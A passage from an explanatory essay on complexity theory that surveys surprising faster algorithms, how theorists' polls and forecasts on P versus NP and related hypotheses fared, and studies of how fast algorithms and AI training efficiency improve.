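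*Subset Sum via Partial Match* (Li and Ye, 2026) uses the first third of the numbers in both lists. The first list takes each of these numbers 0 or 1 times, and the second takes it −1, 0 or 1 times. A number that belongs to the solution can come from 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, and one that doesn't can come from 0 + 0 or 1 + (−1). With 30 such numbers, every solution appears as 2^30 different pairs, and the algorithm needs to find only one of them. It can therefore choose a random remainder and generate only the entries whose sums leave that remainder. This doesn't work if too many of the sums coincide, but then the 1974 method becomes faster because it can treat equal sums as one.

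The longer lists also produce false solutions, which use some number twice or −1 times. Removing them amounts to matching strings of bits against patterns with wildcards. Li and Ye found a faster way to do this, using positive and negative terms that cancel, and proved that similar methods without cancellation can't be fast enough. The resulting randomised algorithm takes about 2^(n/2 − n/450,000) steps.

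OpenAI's algorithm, which takes O(2^(0.49n)) steps, avoids the matching problem. It picks a random prime p somewhat larger than 2^(n/2) and estimates a checksum over all subsets whose sums equal the target modulo p. It then finds the subsets whose sums miss the target by a multiple of p and subtracts their contribution. The remainder shows whether any subset sums exactly to the target. Li and Ye worked independently of OpenAI, so two different proofs show that 2^(n/2) isn't a limit.

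Neither algorithm helps in practice. If the constant factors were equal, Li and Ye's method would halve the 1974 running time only once the input reached 450,000 numbers. OpenAI's would become faster than the 2023 method at about 440 numbers, when both would need roughly 2^216 steps.

Arranging the data differently also disproved a conjecture about hash tables. A hash table stores each item in a place calculated from the item, and tries other places if that one is taken. If one place in 1,000 is free, a program that tries places at random needs 1,000 attempts on average. In 1985 Yao conjectured that, without moving items already in the table, no method that always takes the first free place it finds could do much better for the hardest insertions.

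Martín Farach-Colton, Andrew Krapivin and William Kuszmaul disproved this in 2025. Krapivin had started on the problem as an undergraduate without knowing about the conjecture. Their method divides the table into sections of decreasing size and makes only a few attempts in each before moving on, so no insertion spends long searching a nearly full section for its last free places. If one place in x is free, the method needs on the order of (log x)² attempts, or about 100 in the example if the constant is one. They also proved that this order of growth is the best possible under Yao's rule.

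### Reusing memory

In 1986 David Barrington proved that a program with only five memory states can decide whether most of its n input bits are 1, using polynomially many instructions. Allan Borodin, Danny Dolev, Faith Fich and Wolfgang Paul had conjectured in 1983 that a program with any fixed number of states would need more than polynomially many. Such a program can read each bit repeatedly, but a fixed number of states seems too few to store a count of the 1s.

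To test whether bits x and y are both 1, Barrington's program moves a marker among five positions. If x is 1, it moves the marker one place forward along the circle 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If y is 1, it then moves the marker one place forward along a different circle, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. Next it moves the marker one place back along the first circle if x is 1, then one place back along the second if y is 1. If both bits are 1, a marker that starts at 1 goes to 2, 1, 5 and finally 3. If either bit is 0, any moves for the other bit cancel and the marker ends at 1.

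The program can use such a test as a single instruction inside a larger test. Each layer of nesting multiplies the number of instructions by four, but a formula for the majority of n bits needs only about log n layers, so the total is polynomial in n.

In the tree evaluation problem, each leaf of a binary tree has a value, and every other node has a table that gives its value from the values of its two children. The task is to find the value at the root. The obvious method remembers the left child's value while computing the right child's, and doing this at every level takes about (log n)² memory. Stephen Cook and several colleagues proposed the problem around 2010 as a way to prove that some problems in P need more than order log n memory, which tree evaluation seemed to require. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz solved it with O(log n · log log n) memory.

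Their method stores intermediate results in memory that already holds other data, and later restores that data. Suppose a program wants to add 2 × 3 to a running total, but the only two cells available contain 7 and 5. It can add 2 to the first cell and 3 to the second when needed, and subtract them afterwards. This lets it add (7 + 2)(5 + 3) − (7 + 2)·5 − 7·(5 + 3) + 7·5 to the total, which is 72 − 45 − 56 + 35 = 6. The old contents cancel, so the result would be 6 whatever the cells had contained.

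In 2025, Williams showed how to simulate any multitape Turing machine that runs for t steps in O(√(t log t)) memory. The previous record, t/log t, had stood for 50 years. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the memory needed falls from about 25 billion cells to 6 million. Williams divided the run into blocks of steps and treated the result of each block as a function of a few earlier ones. This turns the whole run into a tree evaluation problem, which an earlier algorithm solves in little memory. He has said he at first assumed he had made a mistake.

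The simulation recomputes the same things so many times that nobody would use it to save memory. It is mainly useful for proving a lower bound. More memory lets a machine solve more problems, so the simulation implies that some problems solvable in order n memory take nearly n² steps on a multitape machine. For single-tape machines, the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a simulation in about t^(2/5) memory, down from √t, which had been the record since around 1970.

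### Removing randomness

Fast randomised tests for prime numbers date from the 1970s. Granville (2004), in *It is easy to determine whether a given integer is prime*, explains that if an odd number n is composite, at least half of the numbers below it are "witnesses", any of which can be used to show quickly that n is composite. The chance that a hundred random picks include no witness is therefore at most 1/2^100. But these tests never prove that a number is prime, and the fastest method that gave a proof took about d^(c log log d) steps for a number of d bits.

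Few experts thought primality testing had reached its limit. In 1986 Juris Hartmanis compared primality to a climber hanging from a cliff above P with a loosening grip, according to the Computational Complexity post *Favorite Theorems* (2004). In August 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena presented a polynomial-time test that uses no randomness (*PRIMES is in P*, 2004). The surprise was how simple the test was. Bornemann's *PRIMES Is in P* (2003) reports that experts were convinced within days.

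If n is prime, expanding (x + 1)^n gives x^n + 1 plus middle terms whose coefficients are all divisible by n. For n = 5 these coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5. For n = 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 isn't divisible by 4. Every composite number fails this test, but the full expansion has n + 1 terms, too many to check when n is large. Agrawal and colleagues compared only the remainders of (x + 1)^n and x^n + 1 after division by x^r − 1, which have at most r terms, and showed that a suitable small r and a short list of numbers in place of 1 are enough. Granville notes that most of the ingredients were already known. He thinks it helped that the three researchers weren't number theorists and knew less about what was supposed to be too difficult.

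Their test takes about d^7.5 steps, and a later version by Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance takes d^6. An older test has now overtaken both. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that trying witnesses in order works in polynomial time if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which specifies where certain functions connected with prime numbers can equal zero, is true. The hypothesis implies that every odd composite number has a witness no larger than about 2(log n)², or 8.4 million for a 2,048-bit number.

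Lenstra (1979), in *Miller's Primality Test*, showed that the test needs the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions. Levent Alpöge announced a proof for these functions, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reran the Lean proof with two separate checkers and found no errors. Miller's test therefore no longer needs an unproven assumption, and with fast multiplication it takes about d^4 steps for a d-digit number, ignoring logarithmic factors.

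Factoring polynomials modulo a prime p was a harder case. Modulo 7, for example, x² − 2 equals (x − 3)(x − 4), because 3² and 4² both leave remainder 2. Randomised programs find such factors quickly. They add a random number to all the roots and separate those that become squares modulo p from those that don't. This separates any two roots about half the time, but nobody could prove that a short fixed list of numbers always works. *Deterministic Root-Finding over Finite Fields with Elliptic Curves* (Spaenlehauer, 2026) cites a 1990 method whose running time grows as √p, which is about 10^50 for a 100-digit prime.

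In October 2026 OpenAI gave a polynomial-time algorithm that uses no randomness. It replaces the random choice with a construction from auxiliary primes, according to *Exact quantum splitting and the structure of finite algebras* (2026). For a polynomial of degree n modulo p, the bound on the running time is ((n + 1)·log₂ p)^(10^12), with the logarithm rounded up. For a quadratic modulo 3, this bound has 778 billion digits.

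The factoring proof had no Lean version when Spaenlehauer wrote about it that month, but the theorem it relies on, about the zeros of another family of L-functions, has stronger support. *Deterministic Polynomial-Time Primality Testing with a Single Binomial Congruence* (Shunia, 2026) cites an extension of the theorem by Cureton and Thorner that has a Lean proof. Spaenlehauer also has a more practical method, which factors polynomials modulo primes above 2^63 on a laptop. But it needs a special elliptic curve for each prime, and nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time without randomness.

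Most researchers had expected that neither problem required randomness. Randomised programs were already fast, so removing the randomness mattered for theory but saved no time.

### Why a list of surprises gives no base rate

| Problem | Earlier record or design | Beaten in | Practical effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph isomorphism | 1983 | 2015 | None |
| Discrete logarithms, small characteristic | 1984 | 2013 | Broke some cryptosystems |
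| SIKE | 2011 | 2022 | Broke the system |
| Subset Sum | 1974 | 2026 | None |
| Nearly full hash tables | 1985 | 2025 | Little, since programs rarely fill tables that far |
| Memory for t steps | 1975 | 2025 | None |
| Primality without randomness | 1983 | 2002 | Little, since randomised tests are faster |
| Polynomial factoring without randomness | 1990 | 2026 | None |

These cases show that decades without progress don't prove that a problem is hard. We can't use them to estimate how often such problems turn out to be easier than believed, because the table leaves out problems for which nobody found a better algorithm. Eight surprises would be 50% of 16 well-studied problems but only 0.5% of 1,600.

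Nobody knows the right total, since failed attempts rarely lead to a paper. Willison (2026) quotes an online comment by Jake Boggan, who spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a question about round trips through networks, and once believed for a few days that he had solved it. He described this work after OpenAI's collection listed a proof.

Some failures to find faster algorithms are well known because the problems are famous. Nobody has improved on roughly 2^n steps by an exponential factor for the Travelling Salesman problem since 1962, or for satisfiability with clauses of any length. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* poses faster integer factoring as an open problem. Someone could still find a faster algorithm for any of these and add it to the table, so they aren't proven cases of hardness either.

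Other failures were unavoidable. If P ≠ NP, decades of work on beating the factor of two for vertex cover by a fixed margin could never have succeeded. Matrix multiplication with arithmetic circuits doesn't belong among the pleasant surprises either, because its exponent turned out to be higher than many experts expected.

The entries aren't independent either. Williams's simulation uses the tree evaluation algorithm, and Joux contributed to the ideas behind both the discrete logarithm and Subset Sum results. Counting every consequence of one idea as a separate surprise would overstate how common surprises are.

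OpenAI's October release comes closer to a usable count because it includes some information about failures. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. It solved 372, so it must have been given more than 3,700. Fewer than 372 turned out easier than expected, since the solutions include proofs of hardness and results that aren't about algorithms. The success rate also covers only one system and problems its developers chose, and a problem the system failed to solve may still have a fast algorithm.

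## How confident complexity theorists have been, and how often they were right

Predictions that theorists made before anyone knew the answer are a fairer test than a list of surprises. Complexity theory has unusually good records of such predictions, mainly because Gasarch has polled the field three times about P versus NP.

### The polls

*The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reported the first round of answers. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch, 2019) gives the figures for all three rounds.

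| Poll | Respondents | Said P ≠ NP | Said P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 | 88% |

The share of respondents who said P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019, almost entirely because people stopped abstaining. Among those who chose a side, the share hardly changed. In 2002, 22 respondents offered no opinion and others gave answers such as "it can't be proved either way". The 2019 poll used survey software that offered only "yes" and "no".

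Gasarch also separated out the respondents he knew to have thought seriously about the problem. In 2019, 99% of these experts said P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of everyone else. The two groups differed more on graph isomorphism, which 70% of the experts and 40% of the others thought was in P. They nearly agreed on factoring, where 31% of the experts and 35% of the others expected a polynomial-time algorithm.

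None of the three polls asked about the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) or its strong form (SETH). In 2019, Paul Beame suggested adding both and said that SETH could plausibly be false even if P ≠ NP. Gasarch replied that he would ask about them next time if someone reminded him.

### Williams's probabilities

Ryan Williams went further than a yes or no. His paper "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity", which was circulating by early 2018, gives a probability for each of a series of open questions. Fortnow discusses three of them in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018):

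- 20% that P = NP.
- 80% that NEXP = coNEXP, which would mean that whenever a problem's "yes" answers have proofs checkable in exponential time, its "no" answers do too.
- 50% that TC⁰ = NC¹, which would mean that circuits with a fixed number of layers of majority-type gates can compute everything that polynomial-size logical formulas can.

Williams warned, in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, that the numbers weren't rigorous and that the order of the problems mattered more.

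According to Fortnow, Williams put P = NP as high as 20% partly because the field had been surprised before. Fortnow thought the figure was nearly 20 points too high. He compared the argument to expecting to win the lottery because other people have won, since it ignores all the theorems that went the expected way. He also said that complexity theory had produced no major surprise since the early 1990s. Some proofs had been surprising, such as the one that primality testing is in P, but the theorems themselves had surprised nobody. This second objection was reasonable in 2018, but it no longer holds, because ETH has since been refuted and ω has been proved to be greater than 2.

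Williams was also right about SETH. In *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview with Peterman from before the refutation, he said he had doubted it since he was a student. Other NP-complete problems, such as Subset Sum, had algorithms much faster than trying everything, and he saw no reason why satisfiability should be different. His attempts to refute SETH failed, often absurdly, but several led to algorithms for other problems, so he found it useful to believe SETH was false whether or not it was.

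### Scoring the beliefs

A Brier score measures how accurate a set of probabilities was. For each statement, we square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), then average the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The three probabilities above can't be scored yet, because P versus NP is open and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists no solution to either of the others. On SETH, any probability below 50% gets a penalty below 0.25, while a probability of 90% would get 0.81.

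Proofs or algorithms settled eight standard beliefs in the autumn of 2026, and we can also score an imaginary theorist who had given each one a 90% chance of being true.

| Belief | What theorists had said about it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Gasarch expected a proof, first by 2011 and then by 2026 | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | A conjecture of Valiant's from 1979 | True |
| Randomness doesn't help programs with logarithmic memory (L = RL) | Gasarch had once expected a proof by about 2019 | True |
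| ω = 2 | Some of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident | False |
| ETH | A standard assumption | False |
| SETH | Doubted by a minority, including Williams | False |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | The common belief | False |
| All-pairs shortest paths needs about n³ steps | A standard assumption | False |

Each of the three true statements adds a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the five false ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 0.03 + 4.05 = 4.08, or an average of 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give.

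Eight statements are too few to show that theorists' beliefs are worse than coin flips, and these eight aren't independent. The refutation of ETH also refuted SETH, and the algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths came from the same idea. If we count each pair once, the score is (0.03 + 2.43)/6 = 0.41.

A bigger problem is that false hardness hypotheses are much easier to settle than true ones. Refuting ETH took one algorithm, while confirming it would have meant proving something stronger than P ≠ NP. Suppose theorists hold 100 hypotheses and 90 are true. If AI systems refute five of the ten false ones but prove only one of the true ones, theorists will have been right about only one in six of the settled hypotheses, despite being right about 90% of all of them.

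The companies also chose which problems to try and which results to publish, so the score is a poor guide to hypotheses that are still open.

### Right about the answer, wrong about the date

Theorists have often been right about whether a statement is true but wrong about when someone would prove it. In the 2002 poll, 79 people predicted when P versus NP would be resolved, and 17 of them named a date before 2020. Juris Hartmanis, who had helped prove the time hierarchy theorem, said 2012, and the mathematician László Lovász said 2017. Jeff Hirst recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure".

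Stephen Fenner was more cautious. He offered to bet $5,000 against a solution within five years, $1,000 against one within ten and $500 against one within twenty, and would have won all three bets. He also offered $200 against one within forty years, a period that ends in 2042.

As a group, the respondents did reasonably well. If we treat 17 out of 79 as a 22% probability of a solution before 2020, the penalty is only 0.05. New Scientist did worse, with a penalty of 0.25. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, recalls that in 2010 the magazine put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%. It based this forecast on a small set of conjectures that mathematicians had already solved, and leaving out the unsolved ones makes proofs seem to arrive sooner than they do.

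More recent errors have gone the other way. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists his own predictions about Unique Games. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046. He counts this last prediction as a mistake, though it was literally right, because he had in mind 10 to 20 years and the proof came within months.

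Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, gives more examples. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. Mathematicians proved this for three terms in 2020. Gasarch thought they might manage four, but that anything longer was out of reach, and then OpenAI proved it for every length. He was also surprised that somebody had proved a new lower bound for a related colouring problem, though he had never doubted that it was true.

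Slow progress can also make people doubt a true statement. BPP is the class of problems that randomised programs can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and P = BPP would mean that all of these problems can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness. In the 2012 poll, all 13 people who answered that question said P = BPP. In 2019 only 61 of 94 did, although 98% of the experts still agreed. One of Gasarch's explanations was that work on removing randomness had slowed down. He wondered whether L = RL, the same question for programs with very little memory, was false. In Computational Complexity's *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019), he added that ten years earlier he would have expected a proof of L = RL by then. OpenAI's proof of L = RL is dated September 2026, so the delay had only meant that the proof was difficult. P = BPP is still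 open.

The 2019 poll asked respondents to imagine that three respected theorists knock on their door at 3 a.m., say that someone has resolved P versus NP, and leave without saying which way. The question set respondents' belief about the answer against their belief about how hard it would be to prove. Of the 89 people who believed P ≠ NP and answered, 72 kept that view and 17 switched to P = NP.

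Someone who believes P ≠ NP could reasonably switch to P = NP on hearing that the question has been settled, but not which way. Suppose you give P ≠ NP a probability of 95%, but think that if it is true, a proof has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing this year. If P = NP, a single clever algorithm could settle the question, so you give one a 1 in 50 chance of appearing this year. The probability of a proof that P ≠ NP this year is then 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095, and the probability of an algorithm showing P = NP is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Once you hear that the question has been settled, P = NP is therefore slightly more likely.

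In 2016 Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that nobody could be completely confident of SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. SETH lasted another ten years and eight months, so whether he was right about it depends on what he meant by the near future.

### Failed attempts as evidence

In the 2002 poll, Richard Karp, who had identified many of the first NP-complete problems, said he believed P ≠ NP. The only supporting argument he could offer was that every attempt to find a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem had failed. Tom Wong gave the same reason in 2019 for thinking that factoring isn't in P.

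How strongly failed attempts to find an algorithm suggest that none exists depends on how likely they were to succeed if one did. Decades of failure also preceded the faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT, so skilled people can miss an algorithm for a long time. But those algorithms improved on the old ones only slightly, or only on inputs too large to occur in practice. A fast, practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem would probably have been easier to notice. Failed attempts are therefore better evidence against large practical improvements than against small theoretical ones.

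Williams said people also believed SETH because it gave them a convenient worldview. If it were true, the textbook algorithms for edit distance and many other problems would be essentially optimal. That made the hypothesis useful, but it wasn't evidence for it. Williams said that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose SETH, deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture because he wanted people to think about something controversial.

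### Webs of linked problems

Researchers have failed to find fast algorithms for thousands of NP-complete problems from different fields. This is stronger evidence that none exist than failure on a single problem would be, because people with different methods and motives have all worked on what turned out to be the same problem. But the failures aren't thousands of independent pieces of evidence, since a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. The 3SUM hypothesis also had many equivalent problems supporting it, and when one turned out to have a faster algorithm than conjectured, so did the others.

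Aaronson makes a better argument in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, based on how reductions connect problems. They link the NP-complete problems into one huge group and many of the problems in P into another. A few problems, such as factoring, graph isomorphism and Unique Games, fall between the two. A single polynomial-time reduction from an NP-complete problem to one in P would prove P = NP. Each new reduction or algorithm could have connected the two groups, but none has.

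The 3SUM problems had never been tested that way. They shared a running time that nobody could beat, but there was no second large group from which they had to stay separate. The separation between polynomial-time and NP-hard problems has also held up in 2026. Unique Games, whose status had been unresolved, moved to the NP-hard group, and the new 3-SAT algorithms still take far more than polynomial time.

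Barak (2012) thinks in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that theorists should take such evidence seriously even without a proof. He agrees with Aaronson that other sciences would by now consider P ≠ NP a law of nature. That seems fair for P ≠ NP, but treating ω = 2 as a law would have been a mistake. Aaronson had been sceptical of his colleagues' certainty about ω because he saw no strong argument on either side.

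### Pretty numbers

Some beliefs about the best possible algorithm are based on little more than taste. Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity that he finds a bound more plausible as a final answer if it is a "pretty number". His first example is the Travelling Salesman problem in which a direct journey is never longer than a detour. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Some people thought 1.5 was optimal and tried to prove it. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the ratio to 1.5 − 1/10³⁶. Nobody thinks that number is final, and Klein guesses that the final answer is another pretty number, 4/3.

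Gasarch applied the same reasoning to matrix multiplication on 25 October 2026, when 9/4 was only an upper bound on the exponent. The earlier records, such as 2.371339, had looked too ugly to be final, but 2.25 didn't. He wrote that he would think it was optimal if nobody improved it within 23 days. The deadline passed on 17 November, and OpenAI released the matching lower bound a week later.

The rule also has clear failures. The number 2 is prettier than 9/4, and its simplicity probably helped persuade people that ω = 2. The n log n bounds for multiplying integers and computing Fourier transforms looked just as natural, and both have been beaten. An ugly number can also be final. The Goemans–Williamson guarantee for Max-Cut is 0.87856…, the minimum of a formula involving an angle, and it is the best possible if P ≠ NP.

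An ugly record is some reason to keep looking for a better algorithm, particularly if the number comes from tuning a complicated method. It is stronger evidence than a pretty record gives that the search is over, because there are many pretty numbers and at most one can be right.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe P ≠ NP, but by the end of 2026 they disagreed sharply about how soon anyone would prove it. Aaronson had said in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, written for the second poll, that a proof could take decades, centuries or millennia. On 25 November 2026, after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and ω > 2, he wrote that he felt "for the first time ever" that a proof was not far. He expects AI systems to prove many more lower bounds.

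Fortnow has changed his mind less. In 2002 he guessed that a solution would come in 2050, but said that nobody had techniques that came close and that it could take five years or 500. In 2019 he said he would always put a solution 50 years away. On 3 December 2026 he wrote in Computational Complexity that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen cooperate to reach the moon, because too much has to be discovered first.

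A commenter named Patrick objected that AI might soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months or days, so to be confident that AI will fail, Fortnow would have to be confident that people would fail over centuries. Patrick also pointed out that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, once seemed hopeless because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

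Some respondents to the 2019 poll had expected machines to help find a proof. Oliver Friedmann predicted that a neural network would find one that people could check step by step, but that they would have no intuition for why it was true. Theorists described the VP ≠ VNP proofs in similar terms in the first days after they appeared. At the time of the poll, Gasarch doubted that a computer would solve P versus NP.

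Speed helps only if the methods extend to P versus NP. Hartmanis expected in 2002 that after the first major separation between complexity classes, most of the others would follow quickly. VP ≠ VNP could be the start of that, although it concerns only arithmetic circuits. Proving P ≠ NP through Boolean circuits would require showing that some NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates, but the November bound for element distinctness is barely superlinear. If AI systems soon proved a bound of order n² for some NP problem, Aaronson's forecast would look much more likely.

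## How fast algorithms have improved across many problems

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US President wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came only from linear programming, where Bixby had measured very large gains. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson objected that one example can't show how algorithms improve in general, and surveyed 113 problems.

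### Textbook problems since 1940

Sherry and Thompson took their problems from 57 textbooks in 11 areas of computing and traced the algorithms for each through more than 1,100 research papers. They included only algorithms that give exact answers, and counted a new one as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case running time in big-O notation. The average problem had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

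This sample of textbook problems is a better guide to how often algorithms improve than a list of surprising breakthroughs, because textbook authors didn't choose the problems for their breakthroughs. The sample may still favour problems with good solutions, since those are easier to teach.

Sherry and Thompson measured improvement by choosing an input size, dividing the number of steps the first algorithm takes by the number the latest one takes, and converting the result into an average yearly rate. They ignored constant factors. One of their problems is finding the run of adjacent numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 there was one that took on the order of n. For a million numbers, that is a trillionfold speedup. Over 40 years, it averages a doubling every year, although all of the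 improvement came in the first five years.

For just under half of the problems, algorithms improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Many of these algorithms may have had no room to improve, since Liu found that most textbook problems already have optimal algorithms. For 14% of the problems, algorithms improved by more than 1,000% a year because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one.

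Progress has also slowed. During the 1970s, researchers found better algorithms for 34% of the problems already known, but the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson don't know whether this is because many problems already had optimal algorithms, because the remaining improvements were harder to find, or because researchers had turned to approximate methods.

### The same exponent at different sizes

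Whether algorithms improved faster than hardware depends on the size of the input. Sherry and Thompson compared algorithm improvements for 110 of their problems with improvements in processor speed on a standard benchmark between 1978 and 2017. The last column of the table is a separate calculation of how much faster an algorithm becomes if its exponent falls by 0.25, for example from 2 to 1.75, and its constant factor stays the same.

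| Input size n | Problems whose algorithms improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Speedup from lowering the exponent by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 5.6 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 32 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 178 |

The speedup in the last column is n^0.25, so it is about 32 times larger at a billion items than at a thousand. If the new algorithm's constant factor were ten times larger than the old one's, the new algorithm would be nearly twice as slow at n = 1,000 but still 18 times faster at n = 1 billion. For the median problem, algorithms improved faster than hardware only when the input had more than about a trillion items.

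Sherry and Thompson checked whether ignoring constant factors had distorted their results. For 65% of the problems, they could calculate the actual number of steps in the first and last algorithms, and including the constants barely changed the speedups. But the algorithms they couldn't check may have larger constants, since complicated methods are harder to analyse. By their measure, the Coppersmith–Winograd method of 1990 multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices about 75 times faster than the schoolbook method, yet they know of no program that uses it.

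Their measure also misses some real gains. They count no improvement when one exponential algorithm replaces another, because large inputs still take too long to solve. They would therefore exclude the 1974 algorithm for Subset Sum, which lowered the number of steps from about 2^n to 2^(n/2). For 50 numbers, at a billion steps a second, that reduces the time from 13 days to a fraction of a second. Sherry and Thompson also leave out approximate methods and improvements that help only on typical inputs, which account for much of the practical progress in satisfiability solvers.

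### Measured performance in six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examines how well programs performed, rather than their proven running times, in satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. When old and new programs had run on different computers, Grace estimated how much of the improvement came from hardware and attributed the rest to software. She concluded that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so if hardware became 1,000 times faster, algorithms contributed a further factor of about 32 to 1,000.

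The evidence for this range comes mainly from games and physics. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year for three. Hardware seemed to account for around half of the progress in both, although the chess estimates varied widely. The split between hardware and algorithms was also about even in physics simulations, but those figures came from a report that argued for more spending on simulation. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time behind the records also rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990, and Grace couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing time. AI Impacts warns that nobody has updated her findings since 2013 and that machine learning has sped up since.

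Choosing test problems after seeing the results can greatly exaggerate progress. Grace compared the best times on 189 satisfiability formulas that appeared in successive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, the best time fell by 35% over two years. João Marques-Silva picked formulas to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, although some of that gain may have come from faster computers.

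The same program can also seem to improve at a steady or an accelerating pace, depending on the unit of measurement. If a chess program's speed doubles every year, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, but its rating rises by a roughly constant amount each year.

### Why hardware and software gains are hard to separate

Programmers write software for the computers of their time, so comparing old and new programs on a new computer favours new ones such as the satisfiability solver MapleSat. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this bias but misses improvements such as FlashAttention, which speeds up language models by moving less data between different kinds of memory but barely changes the operation count.

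Better hardware can also make an existing algorithm useful. In the example with the larger constant factor, the new algorithm is faster only when the input has more than 10,000 items. If computers can hold only 5,000 items when someone invents it, nobody has a reason to use it until memory grows. The speedup then depends on both the algorithm and the larger memory, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

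Larger computers also let people attempt problems they had never tried before. Old programs often can't finish these problems, so comparisons like the one by Koch and colleagues have to leave them out, and therefore underestimate progress.

Faster hardware may help researchers find better algorithms. The blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that there are always plenty of decent ideas, but most are hard to test until computers become fast enough. That would explain why hardware and algorithms have often improved by similar amounts. It also implies that algorithms that do one step at a time should now be improving more slowly than parallel ones, because the hardware for them has also been improving more slowly.

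### Training AI models

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much less computation it takes to train a model to the same level of performance. OpenAI notes that progress is easier to measure for a problem like sorting, because the task's difficulty is clearer.

A comment on the post *Revisiting algorithmic progress* quotes a 2024 analysis of more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023. The analysis found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a fourfold or fivefold reduction a year, depending on which family of models it uses to estimate the effect of extra computation. Both intervals are wide, from 1 to 10 for the fourfold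 estimate and from 2 to 10 for the fivefold one.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Companies often keep secret how much computation they use for training, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. The 2024 analysis also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make its estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

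The Epoch AI post's guess is that the true figure is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Over three years, a twofold yearly improvement would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 8, and a fiftyfold one by a factor of 125,000.

Much of the progress may come from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if the computation needed for training fell tenfold each year, training would have become about a million times more efficient. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. One way to improve the data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself.

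These estimates cover only the computation used in training. DistilBERT also takes less computation to run, since it has 40% fewer parameters than BERT, but other advances make models take more. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. The longer reasoning also increases the computation needed for each answer.

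### How much depends on scale

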